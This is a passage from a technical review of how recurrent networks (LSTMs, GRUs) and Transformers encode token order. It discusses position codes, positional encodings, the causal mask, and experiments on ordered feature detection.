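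That could have been an effect of the surrounding phonemes. To find out whether position itself turns the direction, Momeni and colleagues edited the state with three scaling functions for the position p:

- **Onion:** φ(p) = g ⊙ γ^p + βp + b, as in the GRU study.
- **Decay:** φ(p) = s(p) = softplus(g) ⊙ σ(γ)^p + b. Softplus keeps the starting scale positive, and σ keeps the decay factor between 0 and 1, so the scale can only fall towards b.
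- **Spiral:** φ(p) = R(p) s(p), where R(p) rotates pairs of entries of s(p) in the same way as rotary positional encoding.

In each case the edit adds φ(p) ⊙ (e(new) − e(old)) to the state. It depends only on the position and the old and new phonemes, so a benefit from rotation can't come from neighbouring phonemes.

The rotation applies to the scaling factors, not to the phoneme's vector. For example, if two phonemes differ by (3, 2) in one pair of dimensions, an edit with scaling factors (1, 0) adds (3, 0). A quarter turn changes the factors to (0, 1), so the edit adds (0, 2), which is perpendicular to (3, 0). At that angle the two positions use separate dimensions, as in a subspace code, so the three codes are not entirely distinct. Momeni and colleagues propose testing whether the angle between positions approaches a right angle in larger networks.

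Each edit changed one phoneme in a word, such as turning "plant" into "plint". The table gives the share of edits after which the LSTM produced exactly the intended sequence.

| Edit | Subspace per phoneme | Subspace per neighbouring pair | Onion | Spiral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real word to made-up word | 0% | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Made-up word to real word | 10% | 23% | 90% | 93% |
| Real word to real word | 57% | 70% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

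The spiral edit does best when the result is a made-up word, and most of its lead comes from the fourth position onwards, where the decaying scales are hard to tell apart. When the edit turns one real word into another, the onion and spiral edits are nearly tied. The spiral function has fewer parameters than the onion function, so extra parameters don't explain its lead. Adding rotation to the decay function raised accuracy from 64% to 72%, but adding it to the onion function lowered accuracy from 65% to 62%.

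The code is in the cell vector. In a test with a more flexible scaling function, editing only the cell vector worked in 89% of cases, nearly as well as editing both vectors. Editing only the hidden vector never worked.

Phonotactics, the rules about which sounds can follow each other in a language, also affected the results. The spiral edit succeeded in 72% of cases when the new phoneme was random. Excluding edits that created a pair of phonemes never found in the training words raised this to 77%, and excluding those that created a new three-phoneme sequence raised it to 87%. The LSTM could repeat all of these made-up words when it read them normally, so the failures come from the edit. Momeni and colleagues conclude that the statistics of English shape the position code. A slightly wrong edit may also do less damage when the intended sequence is familiar.

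These results come from a single trained LSTM, so we can't tell from them whether the spiral code is typical of LSTMs, of small networks or of natural words. Momeni and colleagues also analysed recordings from the auditory cortex of nine people listening to speech. The change in response from one phoneme to the next became smaller later in the word. These data are correlational and could not be used to test for rotation.

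The edits all target the state when the network finishes reading, and the encoding may change after that. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) reports that recurrent networks trained to remember a series of stimuli store them in a curved geometry that changes shape during recall.

### A state as a sum of n-grams

The codes above give each token a term that depends on its position. A recurrence can also build terms that depend on several tokens at once. Sun and Lu (2022), in *Implicit N-grams Induced by Recurrence*, start from a simplified update:

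h_t = g(x_t) + A(x_t) h_{t-1}

This is the update of a linear recurrent network, with the vector g(x_t) as the new content. Starting from zero and substituting each state into the next gives

h_1 = g(x_1)

h_2 = g(x_2) + A(x_2) g(x_1)

h_3 = g(x_3) + A(x_3) g(x_2) + A(x_3) A(x_2) g(x_1)

The terms of h_3 involve the last token, the last two tokens and all three. More generally, the state after t tokens is a sum of terms for every n-gram (a run of n neighbouring tokens) that ends at token t. Matrix products generally depend on the order of their factors, so rearranging the tokens changes the terms.

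The two-bit example fits this form exactly. Reading B can copy a into b, because b is 1 only when a is, so A(B) turns (a, b) into (a, a) and g(B) is (0, 0). Reading A sets a to 1 and keeps b, so g(A) is (1, 0) and A(A) turns (a, b) into (0, b). For the text AB, the single-token term g(B) is zero and the bigram term A(B)g(A) is (1, 1), so the answer "yes" comes entirely from the bigram term. For BA, the bigram term is zero and the final state is g(A), or (1, 0).

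If A is the same matrix for every token, and it shrinks and rotates the state, then the contribution of a token k steps back has been shrunk and rotated k times. This contribution spirals toward zero as k grows, and its position on the spiral encodes the token's distance from the end of the text.

The expansion is exact for one layer of a linear recurrent network. For GRUs and LSTMs it is approximate, because it treats the update as linear near a state of zero. For an LSTM, h_t here stands for the cell and hidden vectors together. To measure what the approximation leaves out, Sun and Lu trained models that contained only the n-gram terms. On Penn Treebank, the LSTM version reached a perplexity of 113.2, compared with 109.8 for a real LSTM, and the GRU version reached 111.1, compared with 110.1 for a real GRU. The LSTM version trailed by more in classifying how two things in a sentence are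 related, with an F1 score of 56 compared with 61 for the real LSTM.

They also extracted n-gram terms from GRUs and LSTMs trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Putting "not" before an adjective usually reversed the sign of the score, whether the adjective was positive or negative. A sum of separate word scores can't do this, because a fixed score for "not" would push "good" and "bad" in the same direction.

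### Interference and loss in longer sequences

Both codes have problems with long text. A subspace code needs new dimensions for every position and eventually runs out. An onion code can reuse its directions, but the strengths soon become tiny. In a small model that Csordás and colleagues built, each token has 0.4 times the strength of the one before, so the ninth has a strength of about 0.0007. Rounding errors limit how long a sequence an onion code can store, although their GRUs learned onion codes even with 16-bit numbers. Finding one token in an onion code is also awkward, because reading the fifth token requires removing the first four, and an error in removing any of them carries over to the rest.

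Tokens that share dimensions interfere with each other. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) analysed recurrent networks that store items by adding up random codes for them, and found a capacity of about half a bit per neuron. A token from a set of 30 symbols carries 4.9 bits, so it would need about ten neurons. Trained codes can be denser. The GRUs with 64 entries usually repeated sequences of nine such tokens without error, and nine tokens carry 44 bits, or about 0.7 bits per entry.

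Linear recurrences with fixed coefficients blur distant inputs together. François, Orvieto and Bach (2025), in *An Uncertainty Principle for Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked how well a state of S numbers can reproduce the input from K steps ago. If the inputs are unrelated to each other and K is larger than S, the mean squared error is at least 1 − S/K of the signal's power. At best, the network returns an average over a window of about K/S positions. With 250 numbers and a distance of 1,000 steps, the error is at least three quarters of the signal's power and the window is about four positions wide, so neighbouring tokens blend and their order is lost. The loss is smaller when neighbouring inputs resemble each other. François and colleagues constructed a solution that combines decay with rotation, like the spiral code, and comes within a constant factor of the limit. The bound doesn't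 apply directly to networks such as Gated DeltaNet, which set their coefficients token by token and can skip irrelevant inputs.

A network may also use only part of its state. In *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Dobson and Ragni (2026) counted how many independent directions of past input still affected the state of simple recurrent networks without gates. With 200 state entries and 100 time steps, the count levelled off well below 200. They then built a network that moves each input into its own block of the state, a subspace code by design. It learned to reproduce ten tokens after a gap of 250 steps, which the ordinary networks failed to do, but its state has to grow with the text, as a Transformer's cache does. Dobson and Ragni did not test GRUs or LSTMs, and they leave the effect of gates open.

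In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) altered the text that a trained LSTM language model read before predicting the next word. The model used about 200 tokens of context. Shuffling words within a 20-token stretch hurt its predictions mainly when the stretch was the most recent one, and shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back made no difference. Replacing those distant words with others worsened the predictions, so the model still used which words had appeared there, but not their order. The experiment doesn't show whether the state had lost the order or the model had no use for it, since the exact order of words 50 tokens back may rarely help to predict the next one.

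## Where self-attention gets its order information

An LSTM gets order information by updating its state one token at a time. Self-attention has no such sequence of updates, so a Transformer gets order information from positional encodings and the causal mask.

### Attention without a mask or encodings

Without a mask, the output of an attention head at position i is

output_i = Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k) v_j ÷ Σ_j exp(q_i · k_j / √d_k)

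where both sums run over the whole text. Without positional encodings, each query, key and value depends only on the vector of its own token. Rearranging the text rearranges the terms of the two sums and leaves the totals unchanged, so a token gets the same output wherever it stands. The feedforward network processes each position separately, which preserves this property. The next layer then receives the same vectors in a new arrangement, and the argument repeats up to the last layer.

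Researchers call this property permutation equivariance. For a network f and any rearrangement π,

f(π(x)) = π(f(x))

If the network takes its answer from a marker token or from the average of all outputs, the answer stays the same when the other tokens are reordered. Such a network can't solve an order-sensitive task, however many layers it has. In the terms of *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025), the network can recognise a set of strings only if the set contains every rearrangement of each member.

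Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained Transformers with bidirectional attention to fill in missing words. The models' perplexity was about 4 with positional encodings and 147 without them.

*On the Geometry of Positional Encodings in Transformers* (2026) presents the theorem as proof that positional encodings are necessary. The proof assumes that every token can attend to every other, which isn't true of GPT-style models.

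### Positional encodings

Adding a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer makes the set of input vectors depend on token order. "A B" becomes A + p₁ and B + p₂, while "B A" becomes B + p₁ and A + p₂. These sets are different, so even an operation that treats its input as a set can give different results for the two orders.

Relative encodings change the attention scores instead. The language model T5 learns a number for each distance between two tokens and adds it to their score. ALiBi subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance. Rotary encoding is now the usual choice. *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 among the models that use it.

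Some heads in rotary models attend to whatever token stands a fixed distance back, such as the previous one. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, studied such heads in three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Before rotation, the queries of all tokens in these heads point in nearly the same direction, and so do the keys. Content then hardly affects the score, which becomes a sum of waves in the distance i − j:

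score(i, j) = Σ_l A_l cos(θ_l (i − j) + φ_l)

Here θ_l is the speed at which the l-th pair of numbers rotates, and the strengths A_l and phases φ_l are almost the same for every token. Suppose a head has two pairs of strength 1 with speeds of 1 and 0.3 radians per position, and both peak at a distance of 1.

| Distance back | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast pair | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
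| Slow pair | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | −0.23 |
| Score | 1.50 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.73 |

The fast pair separates neighbouring positions, but its score peaks again, almost as high, at a distance of 7. The slow pair removes that second peak. In the real models, Cheng and colleagues found that the fast and medium pairs produced most of the heads' pattern. The heads kept this pattern on random text, so it doesn't depend on meaning. In other heads, rotary encoding mixes content with position, because a token's content can shift the distance at which its score peaks.

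Some tasks need more than one layer, even with a relative encoding. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) proves that no one-layer Transformer with rotary encoding, ALiBi or no encoding can copy every binary string of up to five symbols. To copy a string, the model has to look back by a distance that depends on the string's length. Two layers with rotary encoding are enough for this task.

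### The causal mask

The causal mask supplies order even without an encoding, because it gives each token a different set of tokens to read. Take the texts "A B #" and "B A #", where # marks the point at which the model must answer. Let attention be uniform, so that each token averages the values of itself and all earlier tokens. The first layer then produces these outputs:

| Token | In "A B #" | In "B A #" |
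|---|---|---|
| A | v_A | (v_A + v_B)/2 |
| B | (v_A + v_B)/2 | v_B |
| # | (v_A + v_B + v_#)/3 | (v_A + v_B + v_#)/3 |

The output at #, the last token, is the same for both texts because it is a weighted sum over the same tokens, and each attention weight depends only on content. This is true for any learned weights and any number of heads, not only when attention is uniform.

The output at B does differ, since it contains v_A only if A came first. The first layer adds this output to B's original vector, so a head in the second layer can still find B by its content, attend to it from #, and pick up the difference. B's state now holds the same precedence information as the first memory bit in the LSTM example, namely whether an A had already occurred.

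Order still affects the result if the second layer also attends uniformly instead of singling out B. In that case, # receives 0.61 v_A + 0.28 v_B + 0.11 v_# for "A B #", and the weights on v_A and v_B swap for "B A #". The earliest token has the largest weight because it appears in every later average.

Irie, Zeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Language Modeling with Deep Transformers*, reported that Transformer language models with many layers work without positional encodings. Irie (2025), in *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?*, restated the result and explained why it takes more than one layer. The claim has these conditions:

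- **Mask.** The model uses a causal mask.
- **Depth.** It has at least two layers. A one-layer model can give different outputs partway through two rearranged texts, as the rows for A and B show, but its output at the last token is always the same.
- **Sensitivity.** Once two texts differ at one position, the outputs of the deeper model differ there and at every later position. Irie calls this being "fully position-sensitive".

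Irie supports the claim with a diagram of two three-token sequences but gives no formal proof. The claim can only be about what a network can do with suitable weights, because a network whose value matrices are all zero passes no information between tokens.

A model can distinguish rearrangements of a text without representing each token's position. In a text made only of As, every attention average equals the same vector, so all the token states are identical in every layer and the model can't distinguish the third A from the tenth. A start marker solves this because, under uniform attention, its weight in the output at position i is 1/i.

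Irie points out that the same rule applies to linear attention. Its updates commute, so it needs either a positional encoding or a second layer. Gated DeltaNet shrinks and overwrites its state, so a single layer can record order.

*Rethinking the Role of Positional Encoding* (2026) shows that one layer without positional encodings can carry out any computation if the model generates text through a sliding window. This is only an apparent exception to Irie's claim, which concerns one pass over a text that stays fully visible. In a sliding window, order determines which token drops out next.

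The mask most directly provides information about which tokens come before others, which is weaker than information about which tokens are adjacent. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) tested masked Transformers without positional encodings on formal languages, including strings longer than those in training. The models performed perfectly on a language defined by which symbols come somewhere before which others, but failed on one defined by which symbols are adjacent.

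### Position in trained models without encodings

Models trained on ordinary text perform well without positional encodings. Irie and colleagues trained 24-layer models on the text of a speech recognition data set and got a test perplexity of 59.2 without encodings and 60.8 with sinusoidal ones. Their 12- and 42-layer models also did slightly better without them. Haviv and colleagues found that encodings helped slightly. Their model with 1.3 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 13.10 without encodings, 12.93 with sinusoidal ones and 12.51 with ALiBi. Some hybrid models, which mix recurrent and attention layers, also omit rotary encoding.

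The attention patterns that Irie and colleagues observed resemble the two-layer example. Without positional encodings, the first layer mostly attended to the current token, and the second and third roughly averaged over the whole text. Layers 4 to 9 attended to nearby tokens, so their inputs already contained information about which tokens were near.

Haviv and colleagues trained a small network, or probe, after each layer of the 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict a token's position (0 to 1,023) from its state. At the start of the model, the probe did no better than chance. Within four layers it could estimate positions, and by the middle layers it did about as well as on a model with learned position vectors. Its estimates were more accurate near the start of the text. Haviv and colleagues suggested that the mask lets a token's state reflect how many tokens precede it.

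Shuffling the tokens before a prediction raised the average loss from about 4 to about 11, so the model depends on order. It could do so, though, without using the absolute positions that the probe decodes.

Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose that the similarity between token states carries position. States at neighbouring positions average nearly the same tokens, so they resemble each other. The size of the effect is easy to work out for uniform attention over values that have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The cosine similarity between the outputs at positions m and n, with m the earlier, is then

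√(m/n)

Position 4 has a similarity of 0.89 with position 5, 0.82 with position 6 and 0.5 with position 16. Positions 100 and 101 have a similarity of 0.995. Neighbouring positions therefore become harder to tell apart further into the text, which is consistent with the probe's less precise estimates.

Zuo and colleagues measured the pattern by comparing each token with pairs of earlier tokens and counting how often the nearer one was more similar. Chance would give about 50%. In six-layer models trained on addition, reversal and two other order-sensitive tasks, the score was 48 to 58% for the token vectors, 80 to 95% after the first layer, and still 76 to 85% in the last layer.

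Chi and colleagues argued earlier that the variance of a state's entries indicates its position, because the variance shrinks as the average covers more tokens. In the idealised case above, the output at position n has length 1/√n. Similarity and variance both carry position information because of this averaging, but training damages the variance signal more. Ordering tokens by variance scored only 43 to 85% in the last layer of the trained models. A position probe also worked better with similarity than with variance as its input in almost every layer.

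The pattern was even stronger before training, at 97 to 99% after the first layer, so its presence doesn't show that a trained model uses it. Zuo and colleagues didn't alter the pattern to test its effect, and they say that neither similarity nor variance can fully explain how models solve such tasks perfectly.

The causal mask alone can give a Transformer enough order information for exact tasks such as arithmetic. Zuo and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Breaking Symmetry When Training Transformers*, trained small models to add three-digit numbers. The task depends on digit order, since 123 + 456 and 321 + 546 use the same digits but have different sums. The models averaged 99.6% accuracy without positional encodings and 100% with them.

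### Absolute position in rotary models

Rotary encoding puts only the distances between tokens into the attention scores, yet attention in rotary models also depends on absolute position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) traces this dependence to two sources that also exist in models without positional encodings.

The causal mask is one source of order information. With the mask, the softmax divides by a sum over only the tokens so far, so the sum has more terms at later positions. A head that scores every distance equally gives the previous token a weight of 1/2 at the second position and 1/10 at the tenth. Suppose instead that each token contributes half as much to the sum as the token after it. The sum is then 1, 1.5 and 1.75 at the first three positions and soon levels off near 2, so absolute position affects that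 head's weights only at the start of the sequence.

The other source of order information is the residual stream. If earlier layers have added information there that varies with position, later queries and keys are computed from it. The first token can attend only to itself, and in Llama and Mistral models it is always the same start marker. Its state was identical across eight different texts at every layer measured, so later tokens can use it as a fixed reference point.

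To measure absolute position, Ruscio and colleagues fitted each head's scores with one free value per distance and checked how much more variance the absolute positions explained. The gain was 25 to 31% for the first five positions and only around 3% for positions 12 to 24. They then removed the mask from the trained models and attributed whatever remained to the residual stream. Its share depends heavily on how they average:

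| Model | All heads | First five positions | Average of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 39% | 62% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9% | 20% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 51% | 66% |

The split assumes that the two parts add up, and that a model trained with a mask still behaves normally without one. The paper's measure also uses the scores before the softmax, but the growing sum enters only afterwards. Removing the mask can change those scores only by changing the token states that earlier layers produce. The drop therefore shows that the mask contributes to absolute position, but not that it does so through the softmax sum.

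The evidence for the first token is more direct. With the mask removed, replacing the start marker's vector in Llama-3.2-3B with that of a random token cut the remaining effect at the first five positions by 40%. Ruscio and colleagues don't explain the other 60%. In a smaller Llama model, the information isn't confined to the heads that attend most to the first token. Disabling them removed only 8% of the overall effect, compared with 17% for the same number of random heads.

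### Positional work in a single head

A Transformer with rotary encoding can rely heavily on a single attention head for a task that depends on distance. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six-layer Transformers to report how far apart two trigger words were in a random sequence. In the rotary model, zeroing one head in the first layer cut accuracy by about 60%, while zeroing any other head made little difference. This reliance on one head didn't appear when a rotary model learned to count trigger words, a task that doesn't require order.

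| Encoding | Distance task | Counting task |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 92.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 3.5% | 77.7% |
| Rotary for part of each head | 88.3% | 97.4% |

Gu and colleagues also found no such head in the model without encodings, but this is weak evidence because that model never learned the distance task. The model's failure does show that a model may not learn to use order information even when the mask makes it available in principle.

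Two further experiments support the idea that one head is enough. Accuracy on the distance task stayed near its best when only one or two heads per layer had rotary encoding. When the model also received absolute position vectors, the first layer used several heads, but the concentration reappeared in deeper layers. Gu and colleagues explain this with a simplified analysis of training, in which a head with a small early advantage gets a stronger learning signal, which increases its advantage. The DeepSeek design in the last row of the table had no indispensable head and did far better at counting.

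### One fixed permutation for every input

A thought experiment that distinguishes the two architectures applies the same rearrangement of positions to every input and leaves the correct outputs unchanged. The new task contains the same information in a different order. In *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for Sequence Modeling*, Jiang and Li (2023) asked whether the new task is harder to approximate than the original.

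Jiang and Li show that, for a Transformer with position labels, a fixed rearrangement of the input tokens doesn't change the quantities that bound the error for a network of a given size. Their proof assumes that the encoding never gives tokens at different positions the same vector, so each vector reveals its position. If the rearrangement moves the third token to position 8, the feedforward network before the attention step can treat label 8 as the original network treated label 3. The attention sums don't depend on the order of their terms, so everything after that step is unchanged. The proof covers one layer with one head, a fixed text length and no causal mask.

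Their recurrent network is a linear one, which computes each output as a weighted sum of current and past inputs:

y(t) = Σ_s ρ(s) x(t − s)

A recurrent network approximates a target well if the weights ρ(s) fall off exponentially with the distance s. If rearranging the inputs moves one to a later position, some output depends on a token that the network hasn't read yet, so its state can't contain that token.

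They tested both architectures on sequences of 32 numbers, swapping the first ten with the last ten. The table gives the mean squared error.

| Target | Recurrent, original | Recurrent, permuted | Transformer, original | Transformer, permuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights fall off as e^(−s) | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.6 × 10⁻² | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Random weights | 5.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

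In the original order, the recurrent network did better than the Transformer on the first target. Its large error after the swap is to be expected, because the first output then depends on an input that arrives more than 20 steps later, which the Transformer could read in advance. On the second target, the recurrent network failed in either order because distant inputs mattered as much as recent ones. These results reflect reading ahead and fading memory more than order itself, and Jiang and Li did not test an LSTM.

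On real data, the permuted task was slightly harder for Transformers too. Moving the first ten items to the end lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 images from 98% to 96% and the BLEU score for English-to-German translation from 26.9 to 25.9. The models started from weights trained on the original order.

The argument only partly holds with a causal mask. If the model must give an output at every position, a masked Transformer can't read ahead, so it has the same limitation as the recurrent network. If it answers only at a final marker, the proof still works for one layer, because the marker attends to every token and the labels give each token's position.

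With more layers, the permutation changes the intermediate states. B's state includes information about A in "A B #" but not in "B A #", so a network that relied on that state would have to solve the task differently, perhaps with more layers or heads. Rotary encoding weakens the argument further because it supplies distances between tokens instead of position labels. After the permutation, a head that had attended one token back would need to attend at a different distance from each position.

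Language models trained on shuffled text offer a rough test. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (Kallini et al., 2024) rearranged English sentences with one fixed permutation for each sentence length and found that GPT-2 models had more difficulty learning this text than ordinary English. *Anything Goes?* (2025) points out that a fixed function can restore the original sentences, so shuffling loses no information. But a model that predicts the next token must also produce the shuffled order, and the sentence's length, which determines the permutation, isn't available to it until the sentence ends. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), which covers GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, found that larger models did learn shuffled and reversed languages and were less sensitive to their structure.

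## Direct comparisons of LSTMs and Transformers on order detection

An LSTM's state and a Transformer's token states can both record which of two tokens came first. Sorodoc, Boleda and Baroni (2021), in *Controlled tasks for model analysis*, tested whether the two architectures learn to do this from examples by training small versions of both on seven detection tasks, two of which depend on order.

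### Seven feature-detection tasks

The input is a sequence of 5 to 30 tokens. Each token has 36 features, each either active (1) or inactive (0). Apart from the features that decide the answer, each feature is active with probability 0.2, so a typical token has about seven active features. A query follows the sequence, and the model outputs yes or no. The model therefore processes the sequence before it has any information about which features will matter.

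In tasks 1 and 2, the query specifies the features directly. In the other tasks, each query stands for one or two fixed pairs of input features, and the model has to learn which ones from the training data. For example, query 2 might stand for features 1 and 25.

| Task | The answer is yes if | Order-sensitive? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The queried feature occurs | No |
| 2 | Both queried features occur | No |
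| 3 | At least one feature of the pair occurs | No |
| 4 | Both features of the pair occur | No |
| 5 | Both features of at least one of two pairs occur | No |
| 6 | Both features of the pair occur, in the right order | Yes |
| 7 | Both features of at least one of two pairs occur, in the right order | Yes |

Task 6 is ordered feature detection. It asks the precedence question for a pair that the model learns only at the end.

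For each task and length, Sorodoc and colleagues generated 100,000 training sequences and 10,000 test sequences, with yes and no answers equally likely. They left one to six randomly chosen features out of every sequence. Otherwise, a long sequence with the answer yes would contain nearly every feature, and a model could guess no whenever any feature was missing.

The Transformer has one layer with one attention head, a causal mask and 100-dimensional vectors. After it processes the sequence, decoder attention averages the token states, weighting them by a softmax over their dot products with the query. A small feedforward network then combines this average with the query to produce the answer. Sorodoc and colleagues trained four variants, with and without sinusoidal positional encoding and with and without self-attention. All four have decoder attention.

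The LSTM replaces both self-attention and positional encoding. In the basic version, the feedforward network receives only the LSTM's last output. In the attention version, the query attends to the LSTM's outputs from all steps, using the same decoder attention as in the Transformer.

### Transformer scores and the order-blind limit

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at length 10, averaged over five training runs. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the best possible score for an order-blind model, meaning one whose answer never changes when the tokens are rearranged.

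| Task | Neither component | Positional encoding | Self-attention | Both | Order-blind limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: both features | 86.2 | 87.7 | 86.4 | 87.7 | 100 |
| 5: either of two pairs | 77.4 | 77.7 | 78.8 | 77.8 | 100 |
| 6: both features, ordered | 56.6 | 80.2 | 92.1 | 90.7 | 75 |
| 7: either of two pairs, ordered | 57.5 | 65.8 | 78.6 | 67.6 | 75 |

The limit for task 6 follows from how Sorodoc and colleagues sampled the data. Half of the sequences are positive. For the negative ones, they chose at random between two types: both features in the wrong order, or at most one of the features. If the two types are equally likely, each makes up a quarter of the data. A detector that says yes whenever both features occur gets the positive sequences right, the wrong-order ones wrong and the rest right:

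0.5 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.75

No model that ignores token order can do better, because a sequence with both features is twice as likely to be positive as negative. The same calculation applies to task 7.

Any score clearly above 75% therefore shows that the model used order. On task 6, the three variants with self-attention, positional encoding or both score clearly above 75%. On task 7, only the variant with self-attention alone does, and by only 3.6 points. The scores of 65.8% and 67.6% on task 7 are better than chance, but they don't show that the models used order.

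The variant with neither component cannot detect token order, because its decoder attention sums over the tokens. It scored only 56.6% on task 6, well below the 75% limit for an order-blind model. Self-attention raised this score by 35.5 points, but only about 17 of those points are above the limit. The rest could come from better detection of the features themselves.

The results on task 4 hint at what went wrong. Every variant learned a shortcut on that task, classifying a sequence as positive whenever one particular feature of the pair occurred. Decoder attention put a weight of about 0.9 on that feature and 0.05 on the other. The shortcut fails only when that feature occurs without the other, which happens in one eighth of the sequences, so it can reach 87.5% accuracy. On task 6 it would score at least 62.5%, and the variant with neither component scored lower than that. A single feature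 is a weaker clue on task 6, where at most 67% of the sequences that contain it are positive, compared with 80% on task 4.

A component can raise accuracy for reasons other than its intended purpose. Task 1 doesn't depend on order, but accuracy rose from 91.3% with neither component to 96.1% with positional encoding and 96.5% with self-attention. Sorodoc and colleagues suggest that the position vectors act as noise that reduces overfitting. Self-attention seems to copy features into later token states, which makes early features easier to find. Accuracy was higher for features near the start of the sequence in models with self-attention, but not in those without it.

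### How self-attention records the earlier feature

Suppose the query asks whether A comes before B. In the model with self-attention and no positional encoding, Sorodoc and colleagues propose the following steps:

1. When the model processes B's token, self-attention reads A's token and adds information about A to B's state.
2. When the query arrives, decoder attention reads mostly B's state.
3. The feedforward network finds traces of both features there and answers yes.

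If B comes first, the mask keeps information about A out of B's state. Detecting order without positional encodings requires two attention steps in sequence. The model has only one layer, but its self-attention and the decoder attention that follows provide both steps.

Their evidence is the decoder attention on the later of the two tokens minus the attention on the earlier one. A positive number means that the query attends more to the later token. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs.

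| Task | Self-attention only | Self-attention and positional encoding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (unordered) | 0.03 ± 0.02 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |
| 6 (ordered) | 0.79 ± 0.005 | −0.14 ± 0.55 |
| 7 (ordered) | 0.46 ± 0.03 | 0.16 ± 0.18 |

On task 6, the later token received at least 79% of the weight on average, with similar results across all five runs. There was almost no difference on task 5, which uses pairs of features in the same way but ignores their order. Sorodoc and colleagues had expected self-attention to combine features on tasks 4 and 5 as well, since both require two features to occur together, but it did so only when the task required order.

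### Combining self-attention with positional encoding

Adding positional encoding to the model with self-attention lowered accuracy on task 7 from 78.6% to 67.6%. On task 6, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, which is within the variation between runs, but attention was no longer consistent across runs. The attention difference had a standard deviation of 0.55, so the model attended mostly to the later token in some runs and to the earlier one in others.

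Sorodoc and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms interfere with each other. Each can track order, and training doesn't lead the model to rely on just one. On longer sequences, the model with self-attention alone consistently performed best on tasks 5 to 7.

A run could read the earlier token and still do well on task 6, even though the mask hides everything that comes later from that token. One possible explanation is a rule that Sorodoc and colleagues did not test for. A's state can show whether B has already occurred, so a model could output yes whenever A is present and its state has no trace of an earlier B. This rule is right for every sequence that contains both features once. It fails only when A occurs alone, so it would score at least 87.5%.

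Positional encoding without self-attention has a different problem. Each token's state is then just its own vector plus a position vector. If A is at position 3 and B at position 7, an average that weights them equally contains

A + p₃ + B + p₇

and if they trade places, it contains A + p₇ + B + p₃, which is the same sum. To use order, the model has to weight the two tokens unequally or read only one of them.

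Reading only one token would explain the score of 80.2%. In a sequence of ten, the closer A is to the start, the more likely it is to come before B. A rule that labels a sequence positive whenever A is in one of the first six positions scores 81% if negative sequences with one feature are as common as those with none. The model may therefore have learned roughly where one feature is without comparing the positions of both.

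The harm from positional encoding may also be specific to such small models. The larger language models that Haviv and colleagues trained did slightly better with positional encodings than without them.

### LSTM results

The LSTMs generally did much worse than the Transformers and lost more accuracy as sequences got longer. The LSTM with attention was consistently better than the basic LSTM. Sorodoc and colleagues show the LSTM scores only as curves in a figure, so the paper gives no exact numbers to compare with the Transformer's 92.1% on task 6.

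On task 1, the attention LSTM matched the Transformers at lengths 5 and 30 but did worse at lengths in between, because it changed its method. At length 5, it spread its attention evenly, at about 0.2 per token, and relied on its recurrent state. At length 30, it put an average weight of 0.85 on the token with the queried feature. The basic LSTM, which can't make this change, got steadily worse as sequences got longer.

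The other exception was tasks 2 and 4, where the attention LSTM beat every Transformer variant on short sequences. The Transformers relied on one feature and ignored the other, while the LSTM solved the tasks properly. The LSTM's recurrence carries information about earlier tokens into each new output, whether or not the network learns to detect it.

### Why the LSTM did poorly on ordered detection

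The LSTM was large enough in principle for Task 6, which has 36 queries, each about one ordered pair. With the two-bit scheme for precedence described earlier, an LSTM needs one cell for each feature and one for each pair, or 72 cells at most. This LSTM's outputs have 100 entries.

Learning such a solution is harder. In Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 experiments, the LSTM had to learn only one distinction about order. Here the network must track all 36 pairs, because any of them may be tested, and about seven features arrive with each token. Each training sequence tests only one pair, which leaves about 2,800 sequences per pair. The 1997 network needed about 31,000 sequences to learn its single distinction, although those sequences were much longer.

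Sorodoc and colleagues trained for up to 100 epochs, which gives a network the chance to memorise the training data. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compares LSTMs and Transformers on sparse functions, which depend on only a few of their inputs. One of these is sparse parity, the parity of a few chosen bits in a string. Both architectures learned it for strings of up to 20 bits, but on longer strings the LSTMs began to overfit, while the Transformers generalised well. Task 6 is also sparse, because only two of the 36 features matter for any one query. Overfitting is therefore a plausible cause, but Sorodoc and colleagues don't report accuracy on the training data, which would show whether the LSTM memorised the sequences or failed to fit them.

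The training settings could also have affected the results. All the models used the same learning rate, dropout and batch size. Sorodoc and colleagues tried other settings and kept the ones that gave the most stable results, but they don't describe tuning each architecture separately. The comparison is therefore evidence that this LSTM learned ordered detection less well under these conditions, but not that LSTMs in general can't learn it.

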